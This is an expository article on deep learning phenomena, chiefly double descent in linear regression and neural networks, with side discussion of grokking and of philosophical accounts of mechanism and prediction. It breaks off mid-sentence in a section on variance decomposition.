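# Grokking, double descent and in-context learning: from named phenomena to mechanisms

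## Labels, mechanisms and what counts as a prediction

Double descent, grokking and in-context learning are three behaviors of artificial neural networks, the models behind most current AI. In double descent, a network's errors on new data fall, rise, and then unexpectedly fall again as the network gets larger. Grokking is a long delay between when a network fits its training examples and when it can handle new ones. In-context learning is a language model's ability to pick up a task from examples in the text a user gives it, with no further training. Researchers named all three before anyone could explain them. Explanations came later, some very detailed, and their value depends largely on what they let researchers predict.

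### How a network learns

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Suppose a network must add hours on a twelve-hour clock, so that 9 + 5 gives 2. There are 144 such sums. A researcher trains the network on 100 of them, the training set, and keeps the other 44 as a test set. The parameters start at small random values. For each sum, the network computes a raw score, or logit, for each of the twelve possible answers, and a formula called softmax turns these scores into probabilities. A program called an optimizer then adjusts every parameter slightly to make the right answer more probable, and repeats this thousands of times.

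The loss measures how wrong the network is. For one sum, it is usually −ln p, where p is the probability the network gives to the right answer. Spreading the probability evenly over twelve answers gives a loss of 2.48, while a probability of 0.99 on the right one gives 0.01. The training loss is the average over the 100 training sums, and the test loss is the average over the other 44. Accuracy is cruder, since it counts only how often the right answer gets the highest probability. If the probability of the right answer climbs from 0.1 to 0.4 while one wrong answer stays at 0.5, the loss drops from 2.30 to 0.92 but the accuracy does not change. Several disputes about "sudden" abilities depend on this difference.

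A network can reach perfect training accuracy in two ways. It can store the 100 training answers as a lookup table, and then it does no better than chance (about 8%) on the other 44 sums. Or it can learn to compute clock addition, and then it gets the unseen sums right too. Good performance on examples not seen in training is called generalization. A network that fits its training set closely but does badly on the test set has overfitted.

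One common remedy for overfitting is weight decay, a penalty that pushes the parameters toward zero. The optimizer then minimizes

training loss + (λ/2)‖w‖²

where λ sets the strength of the penalty and ‖w‖ is the parameter norm, the length of the vector that all the parameters form (the square root of the sum of their squares). In effect, each training step shrinks every parameter by a small fixed proportion and then applies the ordinary correction. A parameter that does nothing to lower the loss drifts to zero.

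Most language models, including those behind ChatGPT and Claude, are transformers. A transformer reads text as a row of tokens, which are words or pieces of words; "9 + 5 =" would make four. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, set out, the model keeps a running list of numbers for each token, and each layer adds to that list:

new list = old list + output of the attention heads + output of the MLP

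An attention head copies information from earlier positions in the text to the current one. It computes a "query" for the current position and a "key" for each position it can copy from, and it copies more from positions whose keys better match the query. In the clock example, a head at the "=" sign could copy the 9 and the 5. The MLP, or multilayer perceptron, then works on each position separately and could compute an answer from the two numbers.

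Every component adds its output to the same running list, so researchers can remove or overwrite one component, which is called ablation, and measure what the network can no longer do. A circuit is a set of components that together carry out an identifiable computation. Researchers commonly accept a circuit when its components alone recover the model's performance on a chosen set of inputs, but Barez and colleagues warn that a circuit found this way may be only one of several that do the same job.

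### Three labels

According to *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (Jeffares and van der Schaar, 2025), Belkin and colleagues coined the term "double descent" in 2019, although others had noticed the effect before. In the older textbook picture, test error follows a U-shaped curve as the parameter count grows. A model with too few parameters cannot capture the pattern in the data, one with too many memorizes the training labels, and the best size lies in between. Belkin and colleagues observed that test error falls again if the parameter count keeps growing. The peak between the two descents sits near the interpolation threshold, the smallest size at which the model can fit its training data exactly. Each point on this curve is a separate network, trained from scratch.

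Grokking happens within a single training run. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained networks on small, algorithmically generated datasets, such as clock arithmetic. In some runs, performance on unseen examples went from chance to perfect long after the network had overfitted. They also found that with smaller datasets, the network needed more training before it generalized. The term has never had a strict definition. According to Jeffares and van der Schaar, researchers call a curve more grokking-like when the delay is longer, the training accuracy is closer to perfect and the final jump is more abrupt.

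The term "in-context learning" came into general use in 2020, when OpenAI researchers described their language model GPT-3. For example, a user types "sea → mer, dog → chien, bread →" and the model continues with "pain", although nobody has told it to translate into French and none of its parameters have changed. The term refers to a behavior and, unlike "grokking" and "double descent", has no single standard curve associated with it.

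"Double descent" describes only the shape of a graph, but "grokking" and "in-context learning" hint at causes that the original observations did not establish. "Grok" is Robert Heinlein's science-fiction word for understanding something completely, and "learning" suggests that something like training happens while the model processes its prompt.

### From label to mechanism

A label names an observed pattern without explaining what produces it. Research could hardly start without labels, but they cause trouble when they are mistaken for explanations. In *When mechanistic models explain*, Craver describes a similar problem in neuroscience with what he calls filler terms, such as "encode", "process" and "represent", which stand in for an activity that the explanation has yet to specify. He regards them as harmless while everyone remembers that the activity is unspecified, but once people forget,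 the terms give only an illusion of understanding.

A mechanism would fill the place. In *Thinking About Mechanisms*, Machamer, Darden and Craver (2000) define mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes". Their standard example is a signal passing between two nerve cells. The first cell releases molecules, which diffuse across a gap, bind to receptors and so change the electrical state of the second. If a mechanism is drawn as A → B → C, the arrows stand for activities, and an arrow whose activity nobody can specify is a hole in the explanation. They call a description with such holes a "sketch", in contrast to a "schema", which is an abstract description that scientists can fill in with known parts and activities and then use to predict results and design experiments.

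They based their analysis on molecular biology and neurobiology and left open how far it extends. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* notes that philosophers in this tradition have generally avoided strict necessary and sufficient conditions, which leaves some room to apply the idea elsewhere. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II*, apply it to language models and emphasize intervention. On their account, one part of a system causes another to change if altering the first, with everything else held fixed, would alter the second. For a neural network, then, a mechanism is an account of the parts and processes that produce a pattern, specific enough for a researcher to predict what changing one of them would do. A mathematical derivation can also meet this standard, provided an experimenter can change its quantities,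 such as the number of parameters or the strength of weight decay.

A mechanism can be wrong. In the 1950s James Watson, adapting an idea of the physicist George Gamow, proposed that RNA has holes of various shapes along its length, and that each amino acid drops into the hole that fits it. The order of the holes would determine the order of amino acids in a protein. The proposal named parts and activities that could produce this order, and it agreed with the evidence that RNA was involved. It was also specific enough for evidence to refute it. It implied that species with very different DNA should have differently shaped holes, and hence different RNA in their ribosomes, the sites where cells build proteins. As Machamer and colleagues recount, that RNA turned out to be very similar across species, so the proposal had to be abandoned.

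Successful prediction also does not show that someone has found a mechanism. Craver points out that a rooster's crowing can be used to forecast the sunrise but does not explain it. He also discusses the model of the nerve impulse that Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published in 1952. It yields many electrical features of many kinds of neuron, yet Hodgkin and Huxley insisted that it did not explain the impulse. The gap between predicting and explaining becomes apparent when conditions change. Craver cites Daniel Povinelli's experiments with chimpanzees, which had to push a peanut out of a clear tube with a stick without dropping it into a trap in the tube's floor. Three of seven animals learned to push from the side farther from the peanut. When Povinelli turned the tube over, so that the trap was on top and could catch nothing, they kept following the same rule, apparently without understanding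 why it had worked.

More detail alone does not solve this problem. Anyone with a copy of a network can write out every multiplication it performs and every update to every parameter, and so reproduce any behavior exactly. Millière and Buckner argue that such a description is useless as an explanation of what the network does in a particular context, and Jeffares and van der Schaar make much the same point. Researchers can use the full arithmetic to find the effect of an intervention, but only by running the changed network, one intervention at a time. The arithmetic gives them no reason to expect that another network will or won't grok.

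### Five grades of prediction

Douglas, in *Reintroducing Prediction to Explanation*, suggests that an explanation is a tool that helps people generate new predictions. Some predictions require much more of an explanation than others, and it helps to distinguish five grades, using clear examples from the history of science.

1. Retrodicting the known curve, which means deriving a result that everyone already had. Ptolemy's astronomy reproduced the occasional backward motion of the planets by adding small extra circles to their paths and adjusting them to fit.
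2. Giving the conditions under which the effect appears or vanishes. On Copernicus's account the backward motion appears when the earth and another planet pass each other, because the observer is moving too.
3. Giving the result of an intervention. From the mechanism of protein synthesis a biologist can work out how changing a single base of DNA would change the protein.
4. Predicting an effect nobody has seen. Augustin Fresnel's wave theory of light implied a bright spot in the middle of the shadow of a round disc, which physicists of his day did not expect.
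5. Predicting the size, place or time of an effect in a new system. Einstein's general theory of relativity implied that starlight passing the sun would bend by 1.75 arcseconds, and two expeditions measured the bending during the eclipse of 1919.

This ranking is not strict, because a formula with no mechanism behind it can give precise numbers for new cases, while a sound mechanism may give only the direction of a change. Interventions show the difference between a mechanism and a regularity most clearly. Roosters regularly crow before sunrise, but silencing them does not stop the sun from rising. Even a precise, successful prediction does not prove that the theory behind it is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) records the argument that the astronomers who correctly predicted Neptune's position relied on some assumptions that were entirely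 false.

An advance prediction is a claim that someone derives from a mechanism before the observation that tests it. In the nineteenth century, William Whewell thought such predictions carried special weight because a theory was unlikely to get a surprising result right by luck. John Stuart Mill replied that they impress only "the ignorant vulgar". Much of the later debate is about whether a theorist used a fact in building the theory, rather than when the fact became known. Astronomers had long known that Mercury's orbit shifts in a way Newton's theory did not account for, but Einstein did not build general relativity from that fact, so on this view it could still count as a real test of the theory.

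The philosophers Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober give a reason for this that anyone who trains networks will recognize: theories can overfit. They use a formula by the statistician Hirotugu Akaike, which estimates how well a model will predict new data as

log-probability of the known data under the model's best fit − k

where k is the number of adjustable parameters. Each adjustable part makes it easier to match the known data, and the formula charges for it. In their example Penny builds a theory on part of the data and predicts the rest, while Annie builds hers on all of it. If nobody can inspect the two theories, Penny's success is evidence that she has not overfitted, and Annie's good fit is no such evidence. If both theories are open to inspection and one can score them directly, the history adds nothing. For explanations of neural networks the first situation is common enough,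 since it is often hard to tell how many definitions and settings an author tried before the curves lined up.

### Counting primes

As part of a wider argument about which explanations are worth pursuing, Jeffares and van der Schaar built a deliberately absurd theory to show that a good fit can be weak evidence. They took one published example of double descent and one of grokking, rounded the networks' parameters, and counted how many were prime numbers. Averaged over ten random starts, the count tracked test performance in both cases, though computing it required no test labels. They also invented an explanation, in which hidden arithmetic symmetries in the training data lead the optimizer to favor prime values.

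The prime count retrodicts both grokking and double descent well because it is a proxy for the size of the parameters, and partly for their number. Neither 0 nor 1 is prime, so a parameter has to exceed about 1.5 before it can round to a prime. In the grokking example, most parameters start within ±1/√n of zero, where n is a count of parameters (±0.01 for n = 10,000), so they all round to zero. Later in training they grow, some reach 2 or 3, and test accuracy happens to rise in the same period. In the double descent example, the larger networks also have more parameters to count.

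Evidence can support a theory that someone built to fit it. In an example from the philosopher Deborah Mayo, reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a teacher adds up a class's test scores, divides, and announces the average. Her claim comes entirely from the data, and the data support it as well as they could support anything, because a wrong average would not have fitted. Mayo's criterion is that passing a test supports a hypothesis to the extent that the hypothesis would probably have failed if it were false. The prime theory would have passed whether or not primes matter. So would a theory about the largest parameter, or about how many parameters exceed 2, or quite possibly about how many round to a multiple of three. A network has so many measurable quantities that some are bound to rise at the right moment. The two curves cannot distinguish between these theories, so the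 prime theory's perfect fit is no evidence for it.

The theory does poorly on the other grades. It gives no conditions under which double descent or grokking should disappear, because one has to train the network and count its prime parameters before reporting anything. "Hidden arithmetic symmetries" is a filler term that predicts neither a new effect nor when the jump will occur in a new network. The theory does suggest an intervention, rewarding the optimizer for prime parameters, but Jeffares and van der Schaar dismiss it as a dead end.

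One can check the role of primes without training a network. Many networks use units that pass positive inputs through unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. Suppose we multiply by 10 every parameter that feeds into a layer of such units, and divide by 10 every parameter that multiplies the layer's output. The two changes cancel, so the network gives exactly the same answers, with the same test loss, even though its prime count may be completely different. The primes therefore cannot be what makes the network generalize. The rescaling also changes the parameter norm, so replacing "primes" with "size" does not by itself give a better theory. A theory based on size has to explain how the size of the parameters affects training, and what would happen if it were held fixed.

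## Double descent in linear regression

Double descent occurs in linear regression as well as in neural networks. In linear regression, a prediction is a weighted sum of input features, and a short formula gives the whole curve. This makes it a good setting for understanding why the peak occurs and what else follows from the same cause.

### The U-shaped curve and what lies beyond it

*Bayesian Double Descent* (Polson and Sokolov, 2025) gives an example of recovering a wavy curve from 20 noisy measurements by fitting a polynomial. A straight line can't follow the waves, but a polynomial of degree 5 follows them well. Around degree 20, the polynomial has about as many coefficients as there are measurements, so it can pass through every measurement exactly, noise included, and it swings wildly in between.

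Statisticians describe this with two quantities. Imagine repeating the experiment many times with fresh noise and fitting a new polynomial each time. The bias is the gap between the average of these fits and the true curve. The variance measures how widely the individual fits scatter around their average. For squared errors,

excess risk = bias² + variance

where the excess risk is the expected squared difference between the prediction and the true, noise-free value at a new input. (Measured test error also includes the noise in the new measurement, which no model can predict.) Stiff models have high bias and flexible ones have high variance, so the sum traces the textbook U. One well-known textbook, *The Elements of Statistical Learning*, drew the usual conclusion: anyone whose model makes no errors on its training data should expect bad predictions on new data.

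Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, kept adding parameters past that point. They took 10,000 images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and computed random features from the pixels of each image. They fitted only the weights on these features, so the model was a linear regression with the features as inputs. As the number of features grew, test error fell, then rose to a peak at 10,000 features, where the model could not classify digits. With more features the error fell again, eventually below the bottom of the U. A model equivalent to one with infinitely many features performed best.

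They proposed that larger models can fit the same data with smaller weights, and that smaller weights produce smoother functions. In a small demonstration, they fitted ten points with 40 random features and then with 4,000. The scaled norm of the weights fell from about 695 to about 159, and the fitted curve became visibly smoother. This could explain the second descent, provided that smooth functions suit the problem, but it does not yet explain why the weights are so large at the threshold.

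### Earlier sightings

Belkin and colleagues suggested that researchers had overlooked double descent because classical statistics mostly used small, fixed sets of features, and people who worked with richer models almost always added regularization, such as a penalty on large weights, which flattens the peak. Loog, Viering and colleagues replied in *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (2020) that several groups had already observed it. In 1989 Vallet and colleagues found a peak in experiments on artificial data, although they plotted error against the number of training examples instead of the number of parameters. A year later Opper and colleagues proved, for very large models in particular settings, that performance improves immediately on either side of the point where the number of parameters equals the number of training examples. In 2000 Duin published curves on real-world data that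 closely resemble those of Belkin and colleagues. The older literature called the effect "peaking", according to *A Survey of Learning Curves with Bad Behavior* (2022).

In an especially odd early result from 1998, Skurichina and Duin took a classifier with as many features as training examples and improved it by adding random features. A good theory of the peak should explain why that works.

The dates also affect how much credit a theory deserves. The peak, its location and the benefit of regularization had all been reported by 2019, so a theory from that year that derives them explains known results rather than predicting them.

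### The minimum-norm solution

Take n training examples with p features each. When p is smaller than n, there is normally one set of weights with the lowest training error. When p is larger than n, infinitely many sets of weights fit the data perfectly, and they give different predictions on new inputs. For example, if the only training example has features (1, 2) and label 5, the weights (5, 0), (3, 1) and (1, 2) all fit it.

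The minimum-norm solution is the shortest of the weight vectors that fit the training data best. Here it is (1, 2), with length √5. Gradient descent arrives at this solution without an explicit constraint on length if the weights start at zero and the steps are small enough. Each step adds some multiple of the training examples' feature vectors, so the weights never gain a component perpendicular to all of those vectors, which would add length without improving the fit.

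Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019), in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, worked out the excess risk of this solution. In their simplest case the features are isotropic, meaning that they are independent of each other and all have the same variance, which we can set to 1. The true label is a weighted sum of the features plus noise. Let r² be the squared length of the true weight vector (the signal), s² the variance of the noise, and g = p/n the number of parameters per training example. As n and p grow large with g fixed, the excess risk approaches

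s² · g/(1 − g)  when g < 1

r² · (1 − 1/g) + s²/(g − 1)  when g > 1

Below the threshold there is no bias, and the whole risk is variance. Above it, the term with r² is the squared bias. The n training examples span only n of the p possible directions, and the minimum-norm solution has no component in any of the others, so on average it misses a fraction 1 − n/p of the signal. With r² = 5 and s² = 1, the formula gives these values:

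| g = p/n | bias² | variance | excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| 1.1 | 0.45 | 10 | 10.5 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 1 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 4.5 | 0.1 | 4.6 |

For comparison, a model that ignores the data and always predicts zero has an excess risk of 5.

### When the larger model wins

The table shows a peak and a second descent, but it doesn't support the idea that bigger is better, because the risk is lowest when g is close to zero. Below the threshold the risk only rises, so there is no first descent. Past the threshold it falls to a shallow minimum of about 3.5 near g = 1.8, then climbs back toward 5.

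This is because every feature in this model affects the label and r² stays the same while p grows. A larger g therefore means a harder problem, with more unknown weights per training example. Comparing small and large models of the same data is different, because a small model leaves out features that affect the label.

Hastie and colleagues also analyze a misspecified model, in which the label depends on more features than the regression uses and the omitted features act as extra noise. If the omitted share of the signal shrinks as (1 + g)^−2 when the model grows, and r² = 5 and s² = 1 still hold, their formula gives a complete double descent. The risk starts at 5, falls to 4.59 at about g = 0.2, rises sharply around g = 1, and falls to 4.09 at about g = 2.8. The second minimum is lower, so the best model has almost three times as many parameters as examples. Larger models do worse, with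 a risk of 4.6 at g = 10.

The features need more structure for the risk to keep falling. Hastie and colleagues consider features that are all noisy readings of the same few hidden variables, much as thousands of pixels may reflect a few facts about a scene. Each additional reading helps average out the noise. In natural settings of this model, the risk past the threshold keeps falling as features are added and is lowest in the limit of infinitely many. Mei and Montanari (2019), in *The generalization error of random features regression*, find something similar for random nonlinear features like those in the MNIST experiment. If the signal is strong enough relative to the noise, models with far more parameters than examples have the lowest test error.

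Whether double descent appears also depends on how the features are chosen. *Two models of double descent for weak features* (Belkin, Hsu and Xu, 2019) obtains the double descent curve with randomly chosen features, and contrasts this with scientific work, where people select or design features carefully. A researcher who already knows which features matter has little to gain from adding many others.

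Polson and Sokolov are more optimistic about overparametrization. The test error of their polynomials at degree 50 is well below its peak, and they conclude that one can skip the search for the best degree, overparametrize, and get a good model "for free". The second descent alone does not support this conclusion, because a model can be far better than the one at the peak and still be worse than a small one, as in the table above.

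### Why there is a peak: small singular values

An example with two training points shows where the large weights come from. Let their features be (1, 0) and (1, 0.1), and let the true weights be (1, 1), so the correct labels are 1 and 1.1. If noise changes the second label to 1.2, the only weights that fit both labels are (1, 2). An error of 0.1 in the label has become an error of 1 in the second weight. This happens because the two points barely differ in their second feature, so only a large weight on that feature can account for the difference between their labels.

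Adding a third feature, with the value 1 for one example and −1 for the other, gives the model more parameters than examples and makes the examples clearly different. The same error of 0.1 in the label now shifts the minimum-norm weights by a vector of length only 0.07.

The general version uses the singular value decomposition, which splits the table of training features into perpendicular directions. Each direction has a singular value σ, which measures how much the training examples vary along it. To find the weight along a direction, least squares divides the matching component of the labels by σ. The effect of label noise on the prediction for a new input is therefore a sum, over all directions with nonzero σ, of

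(noise component) × (1/σ) × (component of the new input along this direction)

In the example with two features, the singular values are about 1.42 and 0.07, so the regression multiplies some of the noise by 14. Adding the third feature raises the smaller singular value to 1.41.

Each term is a product of three factors, and removing any of them removes the peak. If the labels contain no noise and the model omits nothing, there is no error to amplify. Discarding every direction whose singular value is below some cutoff removes the large multipliers. If new inputs hardly vary along the weak directions, wrong weights there have little effect on predictions. For example, for the new input (1, 0.05), the faulty weights (1, 2) give 1.10 instead of 1.05. *Double Descent Demystified* (Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues, 2023) also uses only linear regression and the singular value decomposition to identify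 three factors behind double descent and show that all three are necessary.

The smallest singular value is lowest at p = n because adding features never raises it before that point and never lowers it afterward. *Analysis of Interpolating Regression Models and the Double Descent Phenomenon* (2023) proves this for any table of features. For isotropic random features, the smallest singular value is roughly |√n − √p|, which is zero at p = n.

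The theorem holds whatever the new features contain. They can be random numbers unrelated to the labels and still raise the smallest singular value. This explains the odd 1998 result in which random features improved the classifier.

### What follows from the mechanism

For least squares with one weight per feature, test error should peak where the number of features p equals the number of training examples n, whatever the signal or the noise. With 10,000 training examples, Belkin and colleagues found the threshold at 10,000 features for handwritten digits, grayscale photographs, speech and text. The mechanism also suggests that a method that does not divide by small singular values could avoid the peak. Loog and colleagues report that in the early experiments a linear support vector machine, which looks for the widest gap between two classes, improved steadily with no peak. This is only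 a tendency, though, since *A Survey of Learning Curves with Bad Behavior* cites a demonstration of double descent with the squared hinge loss, a close relative of the loss that support vector machines use.

**Noise raises the peak.** The variance is proportional to s², so raising s² from 1 to 4 raises the risk at g = 0.9 from 9 to 36. Without noise, the isotropic model has no peak, because the risk is zero up to the threshold and then rises gradually toward r². Nobody could infer this condition from the name "double descent". In the misspecified model, the omitted features act as noise, so a peak can occur even with clean labels. That may be why MNIST shows such a large peak although few of its digits are mislabeled.

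**More data can increase the excess risk.** If a model of fixed size has more parameters than examples, adding examples moves it toward the threshold. For example, with p = 100 and again r² = 5 and s² = 1, 50 examples give g = 2 and an excess risk of 3.5. With 91 examples, g is about 1.1 and the risk roughly triples, to about 10.6. The risk doesn't fall back below 3.5 until there are about 129 examples, and it reaches 1 at 200. Vallet and colleagues observed this kind of peak in 1989, but the formula also gives the amount of data needed to get past it.

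Classification shows a similar effect. In one setting of *A Model of Double Descent for High-dimensional Binary Linear Classification* (2019), the data have d features and the model uses about 0.4d of them. Test error rises as the training set grows from d/3 to 2d/3 to d examples.

**A well-tuned penalty removes the peak.** Ridge regression is linear regression with weight decay: it minimizes the average squared training error plus λ times the squared length of the weight vector. The penalty replaces the multiplier 1/σ by

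σ/(σ² + nλ)

which stays small when σ does. In the example with two features, a penalty with nλ = 0.1 reduces the largest multiplier from 14 to about 0.7.

Hastie and colleagues show that for isotropic features the best penalty is λ = s²g/r². In the case from the table, this lowers the excess risk from 9 to 1.6 at g = 0.9, and from 10.5 to 2.0 at g = 1.1. The penalty makes much less difference far from the peak, where the risks are 3.1 at g = 2 and 4.6 at g = 10. With this penalty, the risk increases smoothly with g, so there is no peak and no second descent.

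In their misspecified model, the best ridge regression has its lowest risk near g = 1, where regression without a penalty fails. In the case worked out earlier, its risk there is about 3.2, compared with 4.59 and 4.09 in the two valleys. A researcher who knows the mechanism would add a penalty and might prefer this model size, even though the double descent curve alone suggests avoiding it.

The formula for λ contains r² and s², which are unknown in practice. Hastie and colleagues prove that, when n and p are large, an equally good λ can be found using only the data, by leave-one-out cross-validation, which tests each example on a model trained on all the others. Vallet and colleagues had already shown that some form of regularization helps, but their experiments did not give a rule for how much to use.

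All these results assume fixed features. Hastie and colleagues also prove that certain random nonlinear features lead to the same formula as isotropic ones, so the mechanism does not require the features to be linear in the inputs. They caution that the connection to neural networks holds only when the weights change little during training. A network that learns new features could behave differently.

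### Benign overfitting

A ridge penalty does not always help. In the model with hidden variables, Hastie and colleagues find that the best λ approaches zero once there are many more features than examples. Fitting every noisy label exactly is then as good as any amount of ridge regularization. In *Benign overfitting in linear regression* (2020), Peter Bartlett and colleagues studied when this can happen. Overfitting is benign when a model fits noisy training labels perfectly and still predicts almost as well as possible.

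For that to work, the model has to fit the noise in a way that barely affects its predictions on new inputs. Suppose there are 100 training examples, with r² = 5 and s² = 1 as before. Each has five strong features of variance 1, which carry the whole signal, and 10,000 weak features of variance 0.001, which carry none. Each example has its own random pattern of weak features, and because there are so many weak features, the patterns barely overlap. The minimum-norm solution can therefore match the noise in each label by putting tiny weights on that example's pattern. A new input has a different pattern, so the effects of these weights on its prediction nearly cancel.

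The weak features also act as a built-in ridge penalty on the strong ones. Their combined variance, 10,000 × 0.001 = 10, takes the place of nλ in the ridge multiplier. An approximate calculation gives three contributions to the excess risk:

- about 5/100 = 0.05 from estimating five strong weights from 100 noisy examples
- about 100/10,000 = 0.01 from the noise stored in the weak features
- about 0.04 from the built-in penalty, which shrinks the strong weights by roughly 9%

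The total is about 0.1, even though the model has fitted all the noise. If all 10,005 features had equal variance and shared the signal, the isotropic formula would give an excess risk of 4.96, hardly better than always predicting zero. The total is lower here because some directions are much stronger than others. The weak directions must greatly outnumber the examples, so that the noise spreads thinly across them, but their combined variance must be small enough not to overwhelm the strong ones.

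Benign overfitting and double descent both involve models that fit their training data exactly, but benign overfitting is a property of a single model, while double descent describes how error changes across a series of models. The isotropic table shows double descent without benign overfitting. The risk falls after the peak, but no model that fits the data exactly gets below about 3.5. The example with weak features can show both as the number of weak features changes. With 95 weak features, there are exactly as many features as examples, and the noise produces a huge error. The error falls as more weak features are added, and with 10,000 of them the overfitting is benign.

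## Double descent in neural networks

Researchers have no formula for the test error of a network that learns its own features, as they do for linear regression. Most of what they know about double descent in networks therefore comes from training many networks.

### Model size, training time and data

In *Deep Double Descent*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, standard collections of small photographs in 10 and 100 classes. Some were five-layer convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image, and others were ResNet18s, which are deeper and have shortcuts that skip layers. The researchers varied the size of a network by changing its width, the number of filters per layer. They also trained transformers to translate from German to English and from English to French.

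Many runs used label noise. With 15% noise, each training image has a 15% chance of carrying a random wrong label, which it keeps throughout training. The networks trained for up to 4,000 epochs (passes through the training set), mostly without weight decay.

With 15% label noise on CIFAR-10, the test error of the ResNets fell as width increased, rose to a peak near the width at which they could just fit the training set, and fell again. With clean labels, the peak shrank to a plateau. But ResNets on CIFAR-100 and the translation transformers had a peak even without added noise. Nakkiran and colleagues think that noise is only a proxy for whatever the model family cannot capture. If the labels were scrambled by a fixed rule too complicated for the networks to learn, a perfect classifier could still get every label right, but the networks would behave as if the labels were noisy. The omitted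 features in the regression model had the same effect as noise.

Later experiments also found that noise raises the peak. In *The Effect of Label Noise on the Information Content of Neural Representations*, Umar, Nando Tezoh and colleagues (2025) trained networks with a single hidden layer on 4,000 MNIST digits. They saw almost no peak with clean labels, and the peak rose with each increase in noise. *Class-wise Activation Unravelling the Engima of Deep Double Descent* (2024) reports that noise raises the peak and moves it toward larger models, and that some combinations of model and task have no peak.

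Double descent can also occur within a single training run. In a large enough ResNet, test error fell during the early epochs, rose as the network came close to fitting its noisy training set, and then fell again. A medium-sized network, which only just fit the data by the end of training, had the classical U-shaped test error curve, so stopping early was best. The smallest networks improved throughout. In some runs of the large networks, the final error was lower than the first minimum, so stopping when the error began to rise would have produced a worse network. This late improvement resembles grokking, and some researchers have proposed a common explanation for the two.

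The third form concerns the amount of data. Nakkiran and colleagues trained transformers of various sizes on 4,000 and on 18,000 sentence pairs, and at some sizes the larger training set gave worse translations. More data lowered the curve of test loss against model size but also shifted its peak toward larger models, and models near the new peak got worse. For convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, the two effects roughly canceled over a range of widths, and training on four times as many images brought no improvement there.

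Stopping each run at its best epoch removed most of these effects. One exception was the ResNets on CIFAR-100, which still had a peak.

### Effective model complexity

To bring the three forms under one description, Nakkiran and colleagues defined the effective model complexity (EMC) of a training procedure:

EMC = the largest n for which the average training error on n examples is at most ε

"Deep Double Descent" defines the effective model complexity (EMC) of a training procedure as the largest number of training examples it can fit with an average training error of at most ε, which the paper sets to 0.1. If a network trained for 100 epochs can fit 30,000 images but no more, its EMC is 30,000. Training it for longer may raise the EMC to 60,000, although the number of parameters has not changed. The paper's hypothesis is that raising the EMC lowers test error when the EMC is well below or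 well above the number of training examples, but may lower or raise it when the two numbers are close.

This explains why label noise, additional examples and data augmentation (training on randomly shifted and mirrored copies of the images) all moved the peak toward larger networks. Each makes the training set harder to fit, so a network has to be larger to fit it. Older measures of complexity, such as the VC dimension, cannot account for the effect of label noise, because they depend on the model family and ignore the labels.

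OpenAI's *Deep double descent*, a summary of the same work, describes the peak as occurring "predictably" where models can barely fit the training set. This is true in a limited sense, because the EMC of a new network is unknown before training. Measuring it requires training the network on larger and larger sets until it stops fitting them. A researcher can train a series of networks, note where the training error reaches zero, and expect the test error to peak there. This requires no test data, but the point where training error reaches zero is roughly what "interpolation threshold" already meant.

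Near the threshold, the hypothesis is also consistent with a peak, a plateau or a steady decline in test error. Nakkiran and colleagues acknowledge that they have no principled way to choose ε and do not fully understand what sets the width of the critical region. Their summary of results includes no case of double descent over training time with clean labels. *When and how epochwise double descent happens* (2021) reports that this form requires a critical level of label noise, and notes some tension between its findings and a general rule based on EMC.

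The definition of EMC therefore mostly extends the label "double descent" to new settings. Unlike the label, however, the definition implies that training time and sample size should matter in the same way as parameter count, and it predicts which way the peak should move when researchers make a training set harder to fit.

Far above the threshold, the hypothesis predicts more firmly that larger models do better, but some results conflict with this prediction. *Understanding Overparametrization in Survival Models through Interpolation* (Liu, Cai and Li, 2025) examined four kinds of neural network that estimate the time until an event such as death or relapse. In one, test loss clearly fell a second time but leveled off above its first minimum. In another, the second descent was weak. In the other two, test loss dipped briefly after the threshold, then rose steeply and kept rising.

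Liu and colleagues attribute the lack of a second descent in survival models to the loss function. With squared error, a model can reach zero training loss with finite weights, whereas many survival losses approach their minimum only as the weights grow without limit. This difference cannot fully explain the result, because the usual classification loss, −ln p, also requires unlimited weights to approach its minimum, and Nakkiran and colleagues used it for the image classifiers that did show a second descent.

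### Variance from data and random starts

Nakkiran and colleagues offered an informal explanation of the peak. At the threshold, effectively only one network fits the data, and fitting a few wrong labels ruins the rest of what it has learned. At larger sizes, many networks fit the data, and training can find one that fits the wrong labels with little damage. As support, they classified each image by a vote of five ResNets and found that voting helped most near the peak, where the individual networks were presumably making different mistakes.

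Adlam and Pennington (2020), in *Understanding Double Descent Requires a Fine-Grained Bias-Variance Decomposition*, worked out which source of randomness makes the networks differ. They analyzed random feature regression, treated as a network with one hidden layer whose weights stay at their random starting values. The network's width can then be changed without changing the data.

The predictions of such a network vary because the training data could have been different and because the random starting weights could have been different. Suppose that two sets of starting weights and two training sets give the following errors on one new input:

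| | training set 1 | training set 2 |
|---|---|---|
| start A | +10 | −10 |
| start B | −10 | +10 |

The variance is 100. Averaging over the training sets gives an error of 0 for either start, so the choice of start explains none of the variance by itself. Averaging over the starts gives 0 for either training set, so the choice of data explains none of it either. All of the variance comes from the interaction, that is, from how a particular start combines with a particular training set. In general,

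variance = V(start) + V(data) + V(interaction)

Adlam and Pennington proved that without a ridge penalty, only the variance from the interaction between random initialization and data sampling grows without limit at the threshold. The other two variance terms stay finite, and the bias never increases as the network gets wider. Earlier work had split the variance into two parts instead of three, so the interaction was counted in whichever part came second. Depending on the order, researchers could attribute the peak to either initialization or data sampling.

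They then separated the effect of the training inputs from that of the label noise. One part of the interaction diverges even with clean labels, and another part appears only with noise and adds to it. This agrees with the ResNet results, where noise made the peak larger but was not always necessary for a peak to appear.

The decomposition also gives the result of an intervention. If one trains a network from each of K starts on each of M independent training sets and averages all the predictions, the variance becomes

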